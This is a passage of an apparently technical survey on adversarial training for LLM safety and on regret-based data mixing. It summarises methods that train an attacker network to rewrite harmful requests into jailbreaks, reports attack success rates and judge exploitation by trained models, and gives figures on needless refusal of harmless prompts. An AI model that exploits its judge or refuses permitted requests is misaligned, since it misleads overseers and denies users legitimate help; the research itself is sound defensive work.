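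Paulus and colleagues argue instead that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Both players pay the usual drift penalty, weighted by β. Let s be the original request, c its class (harmful or harmless) and x the generator's rewritten prompt. For each combination of the three, the solver's best strategy is the tilted model from the first section. This solution is unique and does not depend on how often the generator writes x. With the solver's strategy fixed, the generator's problem splits in the same way into one problem per request, and its unique solution is proportional to

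ρ₀(x given c, s) × exp(average R_generator/β),

where ρ₀ is its starting model, R_generator is its reward and the average is over the solver's responses.

The argument needs three conditions:

- Each player can set the probability of every response to every prompt independently. A neural network cannot, because a change to its weights affects many responses at once.
- Both penalties are positive. Without them, a player could be indifferent between equally good responses, and the solver's behaviour would not matter on prompts the generator never writes.
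- The solver knows the original request and its class. The trained solver receives only the rewritten prompt, as Paulus and colleagues acknowledge. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best response depends on how often the generator writes it for each, and the solver's problem no longer separates from the generator's.

A unique equilibrium can also be unsafe. The tilted model still assigns some probability to every response the starting model could produce. Suppose a safe response scores 1 more than a harmful one and β is 0.1, the value used in training. If the starting model produces the harmful response 99.9% of the time, the equilibrium solver still produces it about 4% of the time.

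In practice, the judge compares pairs of responses, and both networks are trained with DPO. A moving average of each network's recent weights generates the training text. The table gives results for the main version, with GPT-4o judging harmfulness. Here, HarmBench consists of harmful requests with attacks prepared in advance, and WildJailbreak also includes harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

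| Solver | HarmBench, harmful answers | WildJailbreak, harmful answers | WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 61.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 98.8% | 33.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 72.8% | 13.6% |
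| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 69.9% | 41.0% |

AdvGame made both models much safer and raised their Arena-Hard scores, but the Llama solver refused about three in ten of the harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weak generator that wrote too few convincing prompts of this kind. On DAN, another set of attacks, Qwen's harmful-answer rate fell from 36.3% to 10.3%, but Llama's fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%.

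A model can score well on safety while needlessly refusing harmless prompts. The model trained with LifelongSA, an earlier method that also trains both the attacker and the defender, gave harmful answers to only 0.1% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, but it answered only 11.2% of the harmless ones.

In further tests on Qwen, freezing AdvGame's generator raised the harmful-answer rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 16.6%. Replacing the pairwise judge with one that scores each response separately raised the rate to 30.8%, and generating text without the moving average raised it to 49.5%. None of these tests replaced only the generator's reward with a zero-sum one, so it is unclear how much AdvGame's choice of reward contributed.

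### MAGIC: a best response to every prompt

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, February 2026) also uses separate networks but keeps the game zero-sum, apart from a formatting bonus for the generator. It models the game as two moves in sequence, because the solver sees the prompt before answering.

In such a game, an ordinary Nash equilibrium can leave the solver performing poorly on prompts the generator never sends, much as minimax regret neglected the ordinary mazes in Beukman and colleagues' example. Suppose the solver's answer to such a prompt scores 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The average score is 0.2, so if the value of the game is below 0.2, the generator gains nothing by sending that prompt, even though 40% of the answers are unsafe.

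A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring the solver to respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the generator never sends. The generator's strategy must also be optimal against that solver. Wen and colleagues define an answer as safe if its reward is at least zero, and assume that every prompt has some safe answer. They prove that at a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every answer the solver might give is safe.

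For a given prompt, let m be the highest reward any answer can earn. The solver could always give an answer that earns m, so its best response must average m. Giving any lower-scoring answer with positive probability would bring the average below m, so every answer it gives must earn m. By assumption m is at least zero, so all of these answers are safe.

The safety guarantee follows from the requirement that the solver is already optimal on every prompt, so it would apply equally to an optimal solver trained in any other way. The proof does not involve the generator, whose purpose is to help training reach that optimum. The proof also requires that the solver have no drift penalty, and Wen and colleagues set that penalty to zero in training.

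The judge labels each answer as harmful or safe and as a refusal or not. The solver's rewards with the published settings are as follows.

| Request and answer | Solver's reward |
|---|---|
| Harmful request, refused | 1.5 |
| Harmful request, safe answer without a refusal | 0.5 |
| Harmful request, harmful answer | −1.5 |
| Harmless request, safe answer | 1.5 |
| Harmless request, refused | 0.5 |

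The top reward is 1.5 for both kinds of request. If the solver can earn it on every prompt, regret is 1.5 minus the reward, and MAGIC's worst-case objective picks the same solver as minimax regret.

A needless refusal counts as safe under the theorem's definition, although an optimal solver would avoid it. A real solver may not be able to tell some harmful prompts from harmless ones. If a share h of these indistinguishable prompts are harmful, refusing them all gives an average reward of 0.5 + h, and answering them all gives 1.5 − 3h. So refusing gives a higher reward whenever more than a quarter are harmful, even if most are harmless.

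Wen and colleagues first trained the generator on worked examples of rewritten requests, because an untrained generator often refused. Training then alternated between the players every 15 steps, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. In the table, WildGuardTest is another set of harmful requests rewritten as attacks. The Self-RedTeam figures for Llama come from Liu and colleagues' paper.

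| Solver | WildGuardTest, harmful answers | WildJailbreak, harmful answers | WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 36.5% | 70.1% | 99.2% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 25.5% | 44.2% | 98.0% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC | 2.3% | 19.8% | 96.8% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 22.8% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam | 6.5% | 40.2% | 99.2% | 42.5% |
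| Qwen2.5-14B, MAGIC | 0.9% | 7.6% | 94.4% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.7% | 65.9% | 99.2% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 9.4% | 21.4% | 93.6% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MAGIC | 1.2% | 14.7% | 96.8% | 24.1% |

Models trained with MAGIC gave the fewest harmful answers in every comparison. The two smaller models remained about as helpful, but the 14B model lost seven points on AlpacaEval. This might be because the reward does not measure answer quality, although the smaller models were trained with the same reward.

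In tests with the 7B model, the game did more to prevent needless refusals than to prevent harmful answers. A solver trained only on harmful requests, without a generator, gave harmful answers to 12.7% of the WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 19.8% for MAGIC, but it answered only 49.6% of the harmless prompts. A solver trained against a frozen generator also gave harmful answers to 12.7% of the attacks and answered 91.6% of the harmless prompts, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 23.5%.

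### Failures the generator misses and the judge misreads

Both safety theorems cover every prompt, but training improves the solver only on prompts the generator writes and similar ones. MAGIC's results show how large this gap can be. On 600 harmful requests, its generator drew harmful answers from the original Qwen2.5-7B 58.0% of the time, but from the MAGIC solver only 9.0%. An untrained generator did slightly better against that solver, at 10.5%, so the trained generator had lost its advantage, as one might expect near an equilibrium.

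Wen and colleagues then ran five automated attack programs against the same solver, using 320 requests from HarmBench. The most successful program still obtained harmful answers to 54.7% of the requests, down from 75.0% for the original model. These programs can make many attempts per request, while the generator made one, so their success rates are not directly comparable with the generator's. The results still show that the solver was far from being safe on every prompt, and that testing it against its own generator was a poor way to find its remaining weaknesses.

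AdvGame shows a smaller gap of the same kind. Its generator, with ten attempts per request, succeeded against the Qwen solver on 11.3% of HarmBench requests, while the best of three outside attack programs succeeded on 25.3%. That program can use unreadable text, whereas AdvGame's drift penalty encourages its generator to write readable text.

Training the generator and solver together widens the generator's search. Liu and colleagues sorted prompts into 35 types and found that a generator trained against a fixed solver used a single type 86.3% of the time, while no type exceeded 30% in Self-RedTeam, which trains both players. By their measure of diversity, the Self-RedTeam generator still used the equivalent of only 4.6 types.

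The judge is the other weak point, because "safe" in these theorems means safe according to the judge. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score responses separately instead of comparing them in pairs, the rewards during training looked better but the resulting solver was less safe. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, and they suggest the networks may have exploited its mistakes.

MAGIC's results also depend on the judge. On unrewritten HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard, which also judged MAGIC's training, rated 1.9% of the 7B solver's answers harmful, while GPT-4o rated 13.4% harmful. For the original model, the two judges' rates were nearly the same, at 25.0% and 25.6%. Part of the gap may come from the solver exploiting its training judge, but probably not all of it, because Self-RedTeam was trained with a different judge and shows a similar gap, 4.7% against 19.4%.

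Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that their gains are real. A solver trained with Qwen3Guard in place of their usual judge, WildGuard, still did well when WildGuard evaluated it. Self-RedTeam also reduced harmful answers in tests with other judges. These checks make it unlikely that the solver just learned one judge's quirks, but they would not detect mistakes that all the judges share.

Regret would help if the judge labelled every possible answer to some prompt as harmful, even a refusal. Such a prompt is like an impossible maze. A generator that minimises reward would keep sending it, while one that maximises regret would not, provided that its comparator comes from the judge's actual scores. Regret would not help with a harmful answer that the judge rates as perfect, because measured regret is then zero, as with the agreeable answers discussed earlier.

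## Uneven training data: the worst source and the largest regret

In many training runs the generator only chooses which data source, such as mathematics, code or another language, supplies the next batch, and cannot write prompts itself. A noisy source can then have the same effect as an impossible maze, because the solver's loss on it stays high no matter how long it trains. A generator that always picks the source with the highest loss keeps returning to the noisy one, while a generator that picks the source with the highest regret moves on once the solver's loss there is close to the lowest attainable.

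For a model that learns to predict text, the loss is the average of −log(probability) over the words that actually came next. Lower loss is better, so the solver's regret on a source is its loss minus the lowest loss attainable on that source.

### A noisy source and a clean one

Suppose the lowest attainable loss is 0.5 on a noisy source and 0.1 on a clean one, and training could produce either of two solvers.

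| Source | Lowest attainable loss | Loss of noise-focused solver | Loss of balanced solver | Regret of noise-focused | Regret of balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Clean | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Minimising the highest loss on any source selects the noise-focused solver, whose highest loss is 0.52, compared with 0.56 for the balanced solver. Its loss is 0.04 lower than the balanced solver's on the noisy source but 0.26 higher on the clean one. Minimising the largest regret on any source selects the balanced solver, whose largest regret is 0.06, compared with 0.30 for the noise-focused solver.

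More capacity does not remove the problem. Even if one solver could reach the lowest loss on both sources, no solver's highest loss could fall below 0.5. Minimising the worst loss would therefore allow a loss of either 0.1 or 0.5 on the clean source, while minimax regret would require 0.1.

As with eva's objective, the subtraction affects the generator's choice of source but not the solver's training on that source.

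Agarwal and Zhang stated the regret version formally in 2022. Writing L(π, P) for the average loss of solver π on distribution P, they choose the solver that minimises

max over P of [L(π, P) − min over π′ of L(π′, P)].

The older approach, distributionally robust optimisation, leaves out the second term. When one solver can do best on every source, the two approaches have different guarantees. In the example, Agarwal and Zhang's theorem guarantees that the trained solver's loss on the clean source is at most 0.1 + ε, where ε is an estimation error that shrinks with more examples. The corresponding theorem for worst-case loss guarantees only that it is at most 0.5 + ε.

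In the algorithm from the first section, the generator multiplies each distribution's weight by exp(η × regret) in every round, where η is a step size. To make the optimisation error as small as the estimation error, the algorithm needs about n² rounds for n examples, or 100 million rounds for 10,000 examples. It also needs the best model for each distribution. Nobody could train a large language model this way, so later methods approximate both the optimisation and the best models.

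### DoReMi's reference model

An early approximation was *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), a three-step method for choosing the mix of text used in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

1. A small reference model trains on the default mix of sources.
2. A second model of the same size trains against a generator, which raises the weight of sources where this model's loss exceeds the reference model's.
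3. The generator's average weights set the mix for a much larger model, which then trains in the ordinary way.

Regret is measured against the reference model's loss. On the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the mix of sources for training a model with 8 billion. The new mix raised the large model's average accuracy on five language tests by 6.5 points and let it match the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. The share of one large collection of web pages rose from 11% to 61%, and the share of biomedical papers from PubMed Central fell from 10.7% to 0.5%. Loss still fell on all 22 sources, including those whose share shrank.

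Xie and colleagues also tried weighting sources by the second model's loss alone, and by how low the reference model's loss was. Neither worked as well as the full method, which is direct evidence that subtracting one loss from the other helps.

However, the reference model's loss will be higher than the lowest attainable loss on sources that the default mix neglects. Suppose that in the example the reference model has losses of 0.52 on the noisy source and 0.35 on the clean one, and the solver has losses of 0.56 and 0.35. The solver's true regrets are 0.06 and 0.25, but its regrets measured against the reference model are 0.04 and 0, so the generator picks the noisy source. PAIRED has the same weakness when its antagonist and solver lack the same skills.

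The source weights also depended on the size of the small models. When these had 1 billion parameters, the generator favoured a different collection of web text. The second model trained at that size had a higher loss than an ordinary model on every source, yet the source weights it produced still improved the 8-billion-parameter model. DoReMi's results are good evidence for the mixes it found, but they do not show that the game came close to a minimax-regret solution.

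Later work on pretraining usually has a different aim, which the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) defines as finding the mix that gives the best performance, usually measured by loss on held-out text. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes two methods, Data Mixing Laws and BiMix, that fit formulas to predict a model's loss from the proportions of its training data. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), one obstacle to adjusting the weights directly is that pretraining usually processes each text only once, so a search for stable weights may use up much of the collection.

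### Specialists as comparators

*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) brought the regret objective to preference training and used a stronger comparator, a specialist trained on each source with DPO. The method then trains one solver on all the sources, while a generator gives more weight to sources where the solver's loss exceeds the specialist's. One version changes how much each source counts in the loss, and the other changes how often training samples from it.

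Their results also show the difference between the lowest score and the largest regret. In one experiment, the sources were general conversations and coding problems. IFEval, like AlpacaEval 2.0, tests how well the solver follows instructions, and MBPP and HumanEval test coding. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the largest shortfall from the better specialist on any test.

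| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | MBPP | HumanEval | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data combined | 15.2% | 39.7% | 37.8% | 47.8% | 14.4 |
| Average of the specialists' weights | 11.5% | 42.1% | 48.6% | 55.5% | 4.5 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 18.2% | 42.5% | 51.4% | 54.9% | 2.4 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 15.6% | 43.4% | 51.1% | 50.6% | 6.7 |

Every solver scores lowest on AlpacaEval. Judged by that score alone, training on the combined data looks better than averaging the specialists, although it leaves the solver 14 points behind a specialist on MBPP. Averaging looks better when solvers are judged by their largest shortfall from a specialist. The reweighting version of AutoMixAlign is best by either measure. It even beats both specialists on AlpacaEval, so a specialist's score is not always the best attainable.

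The method's measure also differs from regret because it counts only the examples where the solver's loss is higher than the specialist's. If the solver's loss is 0.2 higher on half the examples and 0.2 lower on the other half, the source's regret against the specialist is zero, but the method measures 0.1. Training the specialists doubles the total number of updates, however many sources there are.

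*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) applies Agarwal and Zhang's objective to patients who had taken different medical tests. The lowest attainable loss is higher for groups whose tests are less informative. To estimate this comparator, Konti and colleagues train separate models for each group, measure their loss on held-out patients, and subtract a margin for uncertainty.

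They show that only the spread of the estimation errors matters. If every estimate is too low by 0.1, every measured regret rises by 0.1 and the ranking of solvers stays the same. If the errors differ between groups, the selected solver's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable by at most the gap between the highest and lowest error.

Small groups can make that gap large. In an experiment with four hospitals, the margin lowered the estimate for a Swiss hospital with 123 patients from 0.237 to 0.027, so its regret looked 0.21 larger. The method's largest estimated regret in that experiment was 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for competing methods. It did better on a larger health survey, with groups designed to differ more in attainable loss, where its largest estimated regret was 0.278, compared with 0.299 to 0.373 for the others. Konti and colleagues' method also shares information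 between groups in a new way, so the objective may not fully explain either difference.

### Tracking the worst source during training

Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, returned to raw loss in October 2026, despite the title. Their "regret" is a running total over the T steps of training:

Σₜ [highest loss of solver πₜ on any source] − T × L*,

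where L* is the smallest highest loss that any solver can achieve. This is regret over time, not regret on a task. In the example with 0.5 and 0.1, suppose L* is 0.5 and the solver has a loss of 0.5 on both sources at every step. Its regret by this definition is zero, although its loss on the clean source is 0.4 above the lowest attainable.

The generator, which Zang and colleagues call a sampler, receives only the loss on the batch it has just supplied, so its information about the other sources goes out of date as the solver changes. Their method therefore uses a discounted upper-confidence-bound rule, which repeats three steps.

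1. The sampler picks the source k with the highest value of

   average recent loss + 2C × √(2α ln H / Nₖ).

2. The solver trains on a batch from that source.
3. The sampler updates its average for that source with the batch's loss and multiplies the weight of all older observations by β, a number slightly below 1.

Nₖ is the total weight of the observations from source k, H = 1/(1 − β) is roughly the number of recent steps that affect the sampler's estimates, C is an upper limit on the loss, and α controls exploration. While a source goes unsampled, Nₖ shrinks and the second term grows, until the source is worth sampling again. With the theorem's setting for three sources and 10,000 steps, H is about 173. In practice, Zang and colleagues add randomness so that one batch can mix several sources, and they sample more evenly at the start.

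They prove that for K sources the expected regret grows no faster than

K^(1/4) × T^(3/4),

apart from logarithmic factors. The rate comes from a compromise over the learning rate η. The solver's own learning adds a term proportional to 1/η, which favours large steps. Out-of-date information adds a term proportional to η^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T, which favours small ones. Setting η = K^(−1/4) × T^(−3/4) makes both terms equal to the bound.

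Dividing by T gives an average excess of order (K/T)^(1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. The theorem also assumes convex losses, for which every local minimum is a global one. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, and Zang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover neural networks.

### The lowest score and the average

The experiments covered DPO, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (training the solver to imitate written answers). Each entry below compares uniform sampling of the sources with Zang and colleagues' sampler.

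| Training and test | Model | Lowest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, mathematics and instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.15 → 28.52 | 39.36 → 37.89 |
| Fine-tuning, mathematics and instructions | Llama-3.1-8B | 22.07 → 24.22 | 25.98 → 25.29 |
| DPO, code, science and other languages | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.76 → 79.33 | 80.53 → 81.59 |
| DPO, code, science and other languages | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.79 → 77.42 | 81.06 → 81.88 |
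| Reinforcement learning, puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.89 → 21.81 | 28.98 → 28.74 |
| Reinforcement learning, common sense | GLM4-9B | 77.91 → 84.88 | 84.08 → 87.74 |

Zang and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and training data. The lowest score rose in 11 and stayed the same in one. The average score fell in five, including all three fine-tuned models, and rose in the other seven.

The first row shows how much the higher score can fall when the lower one rises. The average covers two tests, so the higher score must have fallen from about 51.6 to 47.3, a loss of 4.3 points against a gain of 1.4 on the other test. If a developer's users make both kinds of request, this trade improves the overall result only when more than about 76% of requests are of the kind with the lower score. A developer who knows nothing about the mix might still accept it as insurance.

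The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. The published percentages are consistent with tests of 512 questions each, which would mean seven more correct answers on one test and 22 fewer on the other. By a rough calculation, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so chance could explain the gain. Across the three fine-tuned models, the lower scores rose by a total of 24 correct answers and the higher scores fell by 75.

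Extra practice on weak sources does not always lower the average, which rose in seven cases. In those cases, uniform sampling evidently had not produced the solver with the best possible average, so the extra practice could still raise it. A developer can expect a trade-off only once training has exhausted these easy gains, or when the network lacks the capacity to do well on every source.

The DPO result for Qwen2.5-3B is the most reliable of the gains, because Zang and colleagues repeated it. Their sampler raised the lowest score in all three pairs of runs, by an average of 2.6 points. It barely slowed training, taking 21.94 seconds per step compared with 21.90 for uniform sampling.

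Zang and colleagues also ran AutoMixAlign on the same data with DPO, which allows a comparison between raw loss and regret. AutoMixAlign's resampling version reached a lowest score of 80.25 on Qwen2.5-3B, slightly above their sampler's 79.33, and 77.37 on Llama-3.2-3B, almost level with their sampler's 77.42. Subtracting the specialists' losses therefore made little difference here, as one would expect if the three sources have similar attainable losses. Zang and colleagues' sampler takes less compute because it needs no specialists.

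A simpler method, which sets fixed weights from estimates of the specialists' losses, did better than both on Llama, with a lowest score of 80.24 and an average of 81.75. On Qwen2.5-3B, its lowest score was only 75.00, below that of uniform sampling, so a developer would have to test it on each model.
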